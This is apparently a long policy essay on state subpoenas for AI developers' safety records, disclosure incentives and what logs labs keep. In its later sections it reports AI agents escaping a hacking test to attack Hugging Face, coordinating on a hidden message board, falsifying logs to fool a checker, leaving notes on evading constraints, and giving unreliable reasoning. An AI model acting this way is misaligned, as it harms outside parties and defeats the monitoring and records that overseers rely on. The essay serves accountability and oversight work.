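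On October 29, 2026, a federal judge again relied on freedom of association to block West Virginia's subpoenas to two environmental groups for fourteen days. Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026) quotes his finding that the attorney general had identified "no consumer who was cheated" and no sale. NJTODAY.NEWS's *West Virginia attorney general drops subpoena of advocacy group's education fund* (2026) reported that in November the same attorney general dropped a subpoena to another advocacy group.

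These rulings would help an AI developer less, because it sells a product and makes claims about it to customers. Its lobbying plans and contacts with advocacy groups might be protected, but its test logs are very different from a reporter's notes. A developer that received a demand just after criticising an official could allege retaliation, but courts presume that officials act in good faith. A nonprofit that publishes criticism of AI companies would have a stronger claim.

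### How long resistance takes

Even a losing challenge can delay a demand for a long time.

| Dispute | Demand issued | Later event | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Choice and New Jersey | November 2023 | US Supreme Court let First Choice sue in federal court, April 2026 | 29 months |
| PFLAG and Texas | February 2024 | Texas's highest court ordered PFLAG to produce records, March 2026 | 25 months |
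| Media Matters and Texas | November 2023 | Appeals court upheld the order blocking the demand, May 2025 | 18 months |
| Media Matters and the FTC | May 2025 | FTC withdrew the demand, April 2026 | 11 months |

These disputes took unusually long because the parties fought them through the higher courts, and most companies negotiate instead. But AI developers release new models much faster than courts resolve such disputes. While Texas and PFLAG were in court, OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1-preview, o3 and GPT-5, at intervals of four to seven months. An enforcer that asked about GPT-4o's tests at its release in May 2024 and met the same resistance would have got its answer in mid-2026. The records could still support a penalty, because the company would have had to preserve them, but they would have come too late to affect how it released the next three models.

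A company faces little risk at first if it openly refuses a Texas demand and waits for the attorney general to sue. It risks contempt only if it defies a final court order. Texas has a separate power to inspect corporate records. Steptoe's *Texas Attorney General maintains authority to demand inspection of business records* reports that companies may ask a judge to review such a request before they comply.

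The *PFLAG* ruling should shorten future disputes in Texas, because the Supreme Court of Texas said that such cases should rarely need an evidentiary hearing and never a full trial. In *PFLAG*, Paxton's office had offered a narrower demand within six weeks, but the trial judge held a full trial and ruled on the original version a year later. In its dispute with Media Matters, the FTC argued that objections should wait until the agency goes to court to enforce a demand. BCLP's *Blocking their own shot* warns that this could backfire on the agency, because enforcement cases are public and it has limited resources to bring them.

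### Who chooses the target?

An enforcer needs little justification for a demand, so it has wide discretion over whom to investigate. Attorneys general in most states are elected, and many run for higher office. Paxton was running for the US Senate when he sued OpenAI in October 2026. Klibanoff reported that Musk, whose Grok chatbot competes with ChatGPT, was funding Paxton's campaign. Grok had drawn criticism for letting users make fake pornographic images of real people, including children. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the images, but Texas took no action against Musk.

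This shows a conflict of interest but does not prove that Paxton acted on it. The FTC and other states were also pursuing OpenAI, and in the previous year Paxton had sued or settled with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox. The Texas AI Act would have been hard to use against Grok because of the Act's sole-intent requirement. But Paxton could have sent Musk's company a demand under the consumer protection law, as he did to other chatbot developers.

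Defenders of demands can point to the *Media Matters* cases, which show that judges will stop an official who uses a demand to punish speech. Judges do much less to limit whom an official investigates. The *PFLAG* opinion calls whether and how vigorously to investigate "political questions" for the attorney general. Judges can also have political leanings. Bloomberg Law's *Child Trans Care Documents Must Be Released, Texas Court Says* (2026) noted that an all-Republican court had overruled a Democratic trial judge in that case. But the opinion rests on the statute's wording and would equally protect a Democratic attorney general's demands.

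Coalitions of states make it harder to dismiss an investigation as one official's project. Fifteen attorneys general signed the August letter telling OpenAI to preserve its records, so suspicion of OpenAI did not depend on Paxton's donors. But a coalition can't stop a member from acting alone, and several offices can share the same bad motive. Paxton publicly urged other attorneys general to investigate Media Matters, and Missouri sent the group a demand that a court also blocked as probable retaliation.

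Disclosure rules help somewhat. In Texas, a demand under the consumer protection law must name the law and the general subject under investigation, which gives a judge something to check the demand against. Campaign finance law lets voters see large donations. But attorneys general don't have to publish a list of their demands or of the companies they decided not to pursue, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they treat rival companies alike.

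These limits do more to protect a company from an abusive demand than to protect the public when an enforcer demands nothing. If Texas never asks Musk's company for its safety records, no court will order the state to ask. The main safeguard is that another enforcer can investigate, as California did with Grok.

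## Does expecting a demand make a company keep more records, or fewer?

An enforcer that investigates still depends on three decisions the company has already made: whether to look for a hazard, whether to write down what it finds, and how long to keep that record. Expecting a demand can affect each decision differently, even at the same company.

The prospect of a demand has its least predictable effect on whether a company looks for problems. The company might run a test so that it has something to show an investigator, or skip the test so that nobody can prove it knew of a fault. Whether it writes down what it finds depends a lot on the result. A clean result is useful evidence, but a lawyer may suggest that an engineer who finds a fault report it by phone instead. Meta faced this choice over its research on children. How long the company keeps a record depends mostly on how near the demand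 seems. Once the company has reason to expect an investigation, routine deletion becomes spoliation, the improper destruction of evidence, as happened with Google in antitrust cases after it let staff chats delete automatically. So the prospect of a demand might lead a company to delete more records while the demand is distant, but fewer once it is near.

### Why silence is not always bad news

An economic argument called "unravelling" implies that companies would publish even bad results without being ordered to. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose five AI labs have scored their agents for rule-breaking, from 1 (rare) to 5 (frequent), each lab has a different score, and customers know that every lab has one. If no lab publishes, customers assume each scored the average, 3. The labs that scored 1 and 2 lose business as a result, so they publish.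 The remaining labs average 4, so the lab that scored 3 publishes too. The lab that scored 4 follows, because customers would otherwise assume it scored 4.5. Customers can then work out that the last lab scored 5, even if it publishes nothing.

The argument fails if customers can't tell whether a silent lab ever ran the test. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the point in 1988. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) applies the idea to companies that must pay to learn how harmful their own products are. In its model, consumers can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or no news, so they judge it by the average of all silent companies.

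Suppose, for example, that the harm done by 400 companies' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that 100 of the companies never tested. The 200 tested companies with harm below about 67 publish their results, while the other 100 tested companies and the 100 untested ones stay silent. The untested companies average 50 and the tested companies that stay silent average 83, so consumers expect harm of about 67 from any silent company. A company that knows its harm is 80 therefore does better by saying nothing. Polinsky and Shavell write that such companies "ride on the coattails" of the ignorant ones. Even if only one company in a hundred had failed to test, about 9% of the others would hide their results.

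A demand can undo some of this. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor can't certify that a company knows nothing, but they point out that the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. So an investigator can often find out whether a silent company never looked or didn't disclose what it found. But the investigator learns this only about companies that receive a demand, and customers usually never hear the answer.

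Requiring every company to publish what it knows can lead companies to learn less. Joseph Farrell in 1986 and Steven Shavell in 1994 had already observed that companies have more reason to learn about a risk when they may keep the result to themselves. Polinsky and Shavell give two reasons for this. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can hide bad results, which makes testing less risky. A company that doesn't test also suffers, because consumers suspect it of hiding something. Mandatory disclosure removes both incentives, so companies test less and know less, although consumers learn everything they do know. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either system can be better for society, but they could not find a simple condition that determines which.

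A demand falls between the two systems, since the company discloses bad news only if someone asks for it. For AI, though, the penalty for silence is probably weaker than in their model, where customers bear the harm and stop buying. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was an outsider. A customer who only wants working code may not care much whether a lab has tested for that risk, so most of the pressure to test would have to come from the law.

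### When is a test worth running?

A small model can show when the prospect of a demand adds to that pressure and when it works against it. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that the company cares about average costs and keeps the results of any test it runs. It has seven quantities:

- *c* is the cost of the test.
- *q* is the chance that the test finds a hazard.
- *B* is what the company saves by fixing the hazard, after paying for the fix.
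- *p* is the chance that an enforcer demands the records.
- *r* is the chance that the fix turns out to be late or partial.
- *K* is the extra liability if the enforcer then has a record proving that the company knew.
- *A* is the cost of having no record when a demand comes, such as the suspicion that the company was careless.

If the company tests, it pays *c*, expects to save *qB*, and expects extra liability of *pqrK*. If it doesn't test, it expects to lose *pA*. It should therefore run the test when

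*qB* + *p*(*A* − *qrK*) > *c*

The chance of a demand affects only the middle term. Raising it makes the test more attractive if *A* is larger than *qrK*, and less attractive if *A* is smaller. So whether a company has more to fear from having a record or from lacking one depends on how often the test finds a problem and how often the company fails to fix it properly.

A lab might be deciding whether to run two tests. One checks whether its chatbot encourages self-harm. Parents and officials would expect the lab to have checked for this, and engineers can usually fix what they find. The other checks whether its agents open files without permission. Few outsiders would think to ask about that, and the lab has no reliable fix.

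| | Self-harm test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test (*c*) | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of finding a hazard (*q*) | 10% | 10% |
| Saving from a fix (*B*) | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| Chance of a demand (*p*) | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the fix is late or partial (*r*) | 20% | 80% |
| Extra liability from the record (*K*) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost of having no record (*A*) | $1 million | $100,000 |
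| Net value of testing if no demand can come | −$50,000 | +$100,000 |
| Net value of testing with a 20% chance of a demand | +$110,000 | −$40,000 |

The possibility of a demand leads the lab to run the self-harm test, which it would otherwise have skipped, and to drop the agent test, which it would otherwise have run. The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold more widely. The prospect of a demand encourages testing most when outsiders already expect the test and any problems it finds are easy to fix, and least when the hazard is unfamiliar and has no good remedy. Unfortunately, many of the hazards that worry AI safety researchers are of the second kind.

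Suppose the lab runs the self-harm test and finds a problem. A written report adds $400,000 of expected liability (*prK*) and saves $200,000 (*pA*), so the lab gains from writing it only if the report makes the fix at least $200,000 more valuable. For a bad result on the agent test, the report would have to make the fix nearly $1.6 million more valuable. A report could add that much, since engineers can hardly repair a complicated fault that nobody has described. But a clean result is worth writing down in any case, so a lab that follows these incentives will have fuller records of its successes than of its failures. The chance that investigators will question the engineers under oath reduces the gain from leaving bad results unwritten but doesn't eliminate it.

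A lab that deletes its agent-test logs after 90 days avoids about 95% of the exposure if a demand is equally likely to arrive at any time over five years. Running the test then becomes worthwhile again, by about $93,000, assuming that the lab has finished using the logs before deleting them and that lawful deletion looks no worse than never having tested. The lab would learn about the hazard, but an investigator who arrived in the second year would find no logs.

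### Four legal settings

The law can change most of these quantities. *Liability that depends on knowledge or intent* makes *K* large because the record helps to prove the violation, and makes *A* small because ignorance is a defence. If *A* is zero, a demand can never encourage a test in this model, and the self-harm test would go from a gain of $110,000 to a loss of $90,000. Texas's AI law mostly takes this form, although its defence for companies that test themselves has the opposite effect. A law could also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but an enforcer would then have to prove that the company avoided the test on purpose.

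*Liability for harm regardless of knowledge* gives companies more reason to look for hazards. The company pays for the harm whether or not it knew, so fixing a hazard saves it more (*B* rises) and a record that it knew adds less to its liability (*K* falls). Polinsky and Shavell find that requiring disclosure makes no difference when companies always compensate their customers in full.

But this depends on the harm being discovered. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied companies that can't fix a pollution problem without first investigating it, and that are more likely to get caught once they have investigated. Suppose a leak does $1 million of damage, and the regulator has a 50% chance of discovering it if the company has investigated, but a 10% chance otherwise. If the fine is $2 million, a company that knows about the leak expects to pay $1 million, which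 equals the damage. A company that hasn't investigated expects to pay $200,000, so it would spend no more than that on finding and fixing the leak, even though the damage is five times as much. Investigating also makes the company more likely to be fined for harm that would cost more to repair than it does in damage. Liability for negligence removes this second problem but not the first.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a higher fine for companies that didn't investigate. In this example it would be $10 million, which again makes the expected fine equal to the damage. They doubt that a regulator could observe how hard a company had looked, and suggest using clues such as whether it corrected or reported the problem. A demand for test records could supply better evidence if the penalty for having none is high enough. A company also can't pay a fine larger than what it owns, so when the possible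 disaster is very large, liability alone would give a developer too little reason to test.

A record-keeping duty can help or hurt, depending on what it requires. A rule that only required AI labs to keep whatever test results they produced would stop the lab in the example from deleting its agent logs after 90 days. The agent test would again lose the lab $40,000, and the lab could lawfully skip it. A rule that required the test itself would raise *A*, the cost of having no record. The lab would run the agent test if *A* rose from $100,000 to more than $300,000.

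The drawback of requiring tests is that officials have to know which ones to require. Polinsky and Shavell say that compulsory disclosure would be plainly desirable if the government could perfectly control what companies investigate, but the rules they describe are narrow. Bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but need not test whether the smoke is toxic. Officials know far less about how AI agents fail than about how mattresses burn, so choosing the right tests for AI agents would be harder.

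*A defence for companies that test themselves* is meant to lower *K*. In the agent example, a 25% cut would be just enough for the lab to break even. By coincidence, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, takes up to 25% off penalties for employers with a safety programme that includes self-audits, according to FindLaw's *OSHA Won’t Routinely Request Employer’s Voluntary Self-Audits Of Workplace Safety and Health*. OSHA treats an audit as strong evidence of good faith if the employer promptly corrects what it finds, but may use the audit to justify harsher enforcement if the employer ignores the findings.

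A condition like that makes sense for blocked fire exits but helps much less with the agent test. *K* applies only when the fix is late or partial, which is also when the company loses its discount. A defence that requires companies to fix problems promptly mainly rewards them for finding problems they can solve. The Texas defence has no such condition, so it could in principle encourage tests for harder problems.

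### Evidence from environmental self-audits

The best evidence on self-testing comes from American environmental law. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe how the brewer Coors reviewed its plant in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors reported the emissions to the state, which would never have known about them otherwise. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines.

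In 1995 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted an Audit Policy to reassure companies in this position. An EPA fine has one part for the seriousness of the violation and another that takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule. Under the version revised in 2000, the EPA waives the seriousness part if a company finds a violation through systematic audits, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 and takes steps to prevent another. The company still pays back its gains. Repeated violations and those that caused or may cause serious harm don't qualify. According to the National Law Review, more than 10,000 organisations have used the policy to report violations at nearly 28,000 facilities since 1995.

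The self-audited violations were mostly minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared 137 self-audit cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with the cases the EPA found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-audited violations but 17.0% of the others. The average fine, before any discount, was $5,674 for a self-audited violation and $17,800 for one in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases.

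How the EPA calculates the discount may explain much of this gap. The telephone company GTE reported 511 violations for not telling authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The EPA waived $2.38 million, or 98% of the fine, and charged only the $52,264 that GTE had gained. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that reporting pays when the share of the fine that the EPA would waive exceeds the company's chance of escaping detection. GTE therefore gained by reporting unless it was almost certain to escape detection. A factory that had saved a lot by not installing a filter might get only half of its fine waived, so it would gain by reporting only if it thought the EPA had a better than even chance of catching it. Some companies may also have reported trivial violations to distract the regulator from worse ones.

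These figures cover what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they found. A company that discovered a serious leak could have fixed it quietly, and Pfaff and Sanchirico accept that regulators might well count that as a success. The result is still discouraging for an enforcer that relies on records, because companies disclosed few serious cases even when offered a generous discount.

Studies conflict on whether pressure from inspectors leads companies to disclose their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined how enforcement affects the decision to self-police, and Toffel and Short later cited it as showing that facilities disclosed more often after recent scrutiny. *Should you turn yourself in?* (2007) likewise found more disclosure at hazardous-waste facilities that inspectors visited often. But *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared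 551 companies that disclosed violations with 551 that the authorities had caught, and found no evidence that inspections increased disclosure. The comparison group may explain some of the disagreement. Inspectors had presumably paid more attention than usual to the companies that were caught, which would hide an effect that a comparison with ordinary companies might reveal.

Some evidence suggests that self-policing makes facilities safer. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studied 19,986 facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, 688 of which had disclosed violations. It matched each discloser with facilities in the same industry that had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental toxic releases than the matched group, or about 0.35 fewer a year from a starting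 average of 1.7. Inspections of the disclosers fell by 17%.

The improvement came from facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23%. At facilities with earlier violations, releases fell by 7%, which could easily have been chance. Matching also can't rule out every other explanation. For example, a new manager might report old violations and repair leaking tanks in the same year, and might have repaired the tanks even without an audit policy. *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2012) describes two earlier studies of audits themselves, with different results. One linked company audit programmes to better compliance with air pollution rules in the same period. The other followed producers of hazardous waste in Michigan and found no significant long-term effect.

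The evidence most relevant to investigators' demands comes from states that protected companies' environmental audit documents from them. By August 2001, 25 states, including Texas, had created a privilege that kept these documents out of court and out of opponents' hands, and most also offered some immunity from penalties. The EPA called the broader laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that passed them. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that the privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

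Guerrero and Innes attribute the reduction to companies auditing themselves more once the results were protected from outsiders. If they are right, some companies had been avoiding audits for fear of having to hand over the records, as in the agent example. Polluters at least had written limits to check themselves against, and inspectors could sample the air and water. AI developers often have neither such limits nor such inspections, so the fear of handing over records could deter them more. But a privilege for AI safety tests would be an awkward remedy for a state that relies on demands, because it would encourage developers to create the records investigators most need while preventing investigators from seeing them.

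## What safety records do AI developers hold, and why do they keep them?

The lab in the earlier examples could avoid a damaging record by not running a test, or by having an engineer report the result by phone. A developer has less choice about records of what its AI agents do, because the software that runs an agent usually logs its actions. So employees choose to write some of a developer's safety records, but software creates many of them automatically.

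| Record | Who creates it, and why | How long developers keep it | Can an investigator read it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results, and drafts of the system card (the safety report published with a model) | Research and safety teams, to decide what safeguards a model needs | Not public | Drafts, yes; raw scores, only with help from someone who knows the test |
| Agent transcripts and tool logs | Software, so that engineers can see what an agent did | No published period; about seven months in one case at Anthropic | Single passages, with some background; the whole set, no |
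| Monitoring alerts and the response to them | Automated monitors and staff on call, to catch misbehaviour and intrusions | Not public | Mostly |
| Training and access logs | Software, to track training runs and show who used which system | Not public | Rarely |
| Incident reviews | Engineers, lawyers and outside experts, to find the cause | Not public | Yes, unless privileged |
| Risk sign-offs | Safety committees and executives, to approve a release or a plan | Not public | Yes |
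| Internal chat and staff concerns | Employees, in the course of their work | Not public | Yes, apart from the jargon |
| Customers' chats | Users and the model | At OpenAI, up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Yes, one at a time |

Customers' chats are the only records in the table with a fixed retention period, because OpenAI has made its customers promises about privacy. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the 30-day limit for these chats and for logs of what business customers send through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never logs their inputs or outputs. If an agent running on such an account broke into another company's systems, OpenAI would presumably have no transcript to hand over.

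Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a retention period for the other records. The best evidence of how long they keep them is what each company could still find when it later searched. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered from stored transcripts that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. It then searched 481 million transcripts for similar cases. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a review of agents' reasoning from training runs that began in May and June. This doesn't prove that either company keeps every transcript that long.

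### Agent transcripts as evidence

A transcript contains the agent's instructions, its reasoning, each action it took with a software tool and what the tool returned, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Engineers want this detail partly to tell whether an agent solved a problem or cheated. No lawyer reviews the text before it is recorded, and it can include statements that few employees would put in an email. One of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 wrote, in reasoning that OpenAI later published, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

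METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, learned a lot from records like these. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how their hacking test was scored. The Iowa Attorney General's Office and other states, which did not have access to the agents' reasoning, had said in their preservation letter that the aim was to steal an answer key.

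But transcripts mainly show what the agents did. A company's liability may depend on what its employees knew, and to find that out an investigator needs the alerts and the messages staff wrote about them. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI says that a security tool alerted staff to unusual network activity on June 27. The responders traced it to agents that were using an internal software server as an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also says that the leaders who handled another alert on July 5 did not know about the message board. Six days later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The report gives only a few sentences on these decisions. An investigator would want to know who saw the June alert, what they wrote about it and whom they told. The Alabama Attorney General asked for all documents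 about the testing that led to the break-in, which should include those messages.

Records of sign-offs could show who accepted a risk. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are adequate and advises the company's leaders. Records of dismissed warnings may be even more useful to an investigator. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives. A log of such a decision would show that an employee had seen the warning.

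A developer can also hold evidence of a hazard that none of its employees has read. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January case. The company came across the missing transcripts while gathering material to share with an outside organization, METR. Under a law that punishes a company only for what it knew or intended, though, an unread transcript may do little to prove a violation.

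### Too much to read, and parts missing

METR's transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If all 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens, they would total about two billion words, and one person reading full time would need roughly 65 years to finish them. Alabama's subpoena required OpenAI to supply documents as images of letter-sized pages unless the two sides agreed otherwise. At 500 words a page, the transcripts would fill 3.9 million pages.

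METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. These agents missed data, invented differences between sets of transcripts, and tended to side with whichever agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it. A state attorney general's office would face the same problem, probably with a smaller budget and less help from OpenAI's engineers.

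Most of the transcripts also lacked small parts, often because a reset had wiped an agent's recent activity, and none gave the time of each action. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them by making the log show one command while the computer ran another, hoping to fool a program they believed would check their work. METR found only small, obvious trials of this trick, but more skilful tampering would be harder to spot. A company's lawyers could challenge a transcript in court by raising the possibility of undetected tampering.

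Repairs can remove evidence too. When OpenAI rebuilt the software server in early July, it cleared the agents' first message board from the live system, but it had preserved the old server's storage, which would help any investigator.

Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the risk report Anthropic published in August, describes a filter meant to catch requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filter did not run on the chats of about 50,000 contractors who were giving feedback on Anthropic's models, because someone had used a switch that turned off blocking and also turned off the log of suspicious chats. An earlier Anthropic risk report, published in February 2026, did not assess the contractors' chats. But Anthropic had kept all 133 million conversations, so it could scan them afterwards. Staff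 read 62 flagged conversations and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

In another case in the August report, an agent deleted a large number of tasks, and Anthropic couldn't find out why because it had no execution logs. OpenAI lost part of its customers' audit logs between November 2025 and February 2026 because of a faulty setting, and learned of the loss from a customer. OpenAI could rebuild many entries but not the details of who had made each change. Nothing suggests that either company wanted these records gone, which would make it hard to punish the loss as spoliation.

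### Does an agent's reasoning explain its actions?

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had apparently attacked real companies because they believed they were in a simulation. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in one. Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims based on that reasoning alone.

Its researchers had tested the explanation by restarting one model, Claude Mythos 5, at various points in the transcript and editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when they removed all doubt that the internet was real. It also acknowledged possible harm more readily when they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

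An investigator with only the transcript might well have accepted the simulation story. Testing it requires running the model again, which the developer may not allow. METR could not use the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. Training can also make written reasoning less trustworthy. Anthropic tries not to train on models' reasoning, because doing so could teach a model to hide its real reasons, but it found that it had accidentally done this in a fraction of its runs. The log of an agent's actions is usually better evidence than the agent's explanation of them.

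### How The New York Times stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

A copyright case is the clearest public example of a lawsuit changing what records an AI developer keeps. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles. The Times and other publishers wanted users' chats to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. The Decoder reported that the publishers accused OpenAI of destroying evidence by automatically deleting chats.

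On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, in separate storage, "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered temporary chats and the answers that paying API customers received (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). It didn't affect the enterprise and education versions of ChatGPT or customers with zero-data-retention agreements.

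OpenAI objected that the order made it break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. It also warned that storing chats for longer would create new risks of a data breach. According to Dataconomy, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objections and pointed out that OpenAI's terms of service allowed it to keep data for legal reasons. A few users tried to intervene, but the court refused because they weren't parties to the lawsuit, according to an article reposted by aggregoctt.

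The two sides eventually agreed to end the order. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from September 26, after four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving the output of accounts linked to dozens of websites the publishers had named. The ordinary duty to preserve relevant electronic evidence still applied.

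In a separate dispute, the publishers and OpenAI fought over which chats the publishers could see. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, then proposed searching it and handing over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, and OpenAI complied.

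The 20 million chats probably did not include those that OpenAI had saved under the preservation order. OpenAI drew the sample from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), and in October 2025 it said it was not handing over the data it had set aside. It could sample instead from the logs it keeps in the ordinary course of business, which Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) puts in the tens of billions.

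A legal hold can suspend a developer's normal deletion almost completely, but it can't recover records already deleted. OpenAI's saved data starts in April 2025, presumably because chats that users had deleted more than 30 days before the order no longer existed. An enforcer that wanted agent transcripts from safety tests would face a weaker privacy objection, since most of these tests involve no customers, but the developer could still object to the cost of storing them.

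### Why each record exists

Developers keep transcripts, alerts and access logs mainly to repair faults and investigate intrusions, so they have little reason to keep them once that work is over. OpenAI preserved the compromised server's storage on July 5, eleven days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Security teams commonly do this, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI expected a lawsuit.

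Records written for publication are easier to read, but the company has more control over what goes into them. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied confidential information about how they monitor their own agents. Each company could redact this information or withdraw from the project without METR telling anyone. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, partly to protect its relationships with the companies.

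Some developers release more. Anthropic published the full transcript of the Claude Mythos 5 incident. But when Casar, a member of Congress, asked the company for logs of its incidents, it didn't release them, as he complained in a follow-up letter (Casar, 2026). His letters were requests, not legal demands.

A developer may also keep a record because a law requires it, as some AI statutes do. OpenAI's 30-day limits all make an exception for data it must keep for legal reasons.

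There is very little direct evidence of AI developers writing or deleting safety records because they expect a *lawsuit*. The best example is OpenAI's technical report, which describes outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, as "retained to assist counsel". Companies use such wording to support a claim of privilege, like the one that succeeded in *Kellogg Brown & Root*. But OpenAI also says in the report that CrowdStrike helped to check its findings and suggest changes to its technology and policies. That sounds more like the report that Capital One had to hand over.

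Law firms have advised companies covered by Texas's AI law on what to write, but their advice doesn't show whether AI developers follow it. No developer's internal policy on deleting transcripts or staff chat appears to be public, and no employee's account of lawyers telling engineers what to leave out appears to be public either. If Alabama ever publishes OpenAI's answer about missing documents, it could be the first direct evidence of what developers do in practice.

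## What have demands to AI developers brought out so far?

Alabama has not published OpenAI's answers, but California has disclosed part of what the company told the state's investigators. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI and wrote that the company had admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. That appears to be the most important safety fact an enforcer has so far obtained from an AI developer.

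Bonta had been investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

### From the break-in to the lawsuit

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, according to Benzinga's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI Over ‘Rogue AI’ Hack* (2026). OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own system was responsible, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Three days later, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for about a week.

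The fifteen attorneys general, including Iowa's, who wrote to OpenAI on August 3 relied on these accounts. They quoted Reuters for some of the most damaging details: an agent had left notes on how to get free of OpenAI's constraints, monitoring systems had been found disconnected in earlier tests, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many tests running at once. Besides telling OpenAI to keep its records, the attorneys general asked it to stop prompting models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it had the tests under control, and to promise that no employee would suffer for whistleblowing, though a letter can't compel a company to do either.

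Alabama's subpoena of August 20 was compulsory. The sixteen requests in the Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* fall into four groups:

- *The break-in itself.* Alabama wanted every document about it and about the testing that led to it, the names of everyone involved, a list of the systems the agents touched, and evidence of any harm to anyone.
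- *Safeguards.* OpenAI had to describe the safety measures around the test and produce its policies for evaluating models safely, along with any complaints that such policies were missing.
- *Other incidents.* These requests covered any other case in which a model used someone else's credentials, entered a system without permission or left notes for later versions of itself. Alabama also asked about every use of ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents had been taking.
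- *Staff concerns.* OpenAI had to name everyone who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and produce the related documents.

The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the subpoena's requests about staff concerns and other incidents have no time limit. Alabama also defined "OpenAI" to include its board members and the nonprofit foundation. The subpoena would therefore cover an old warning to the board about a different model, even if the warning had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

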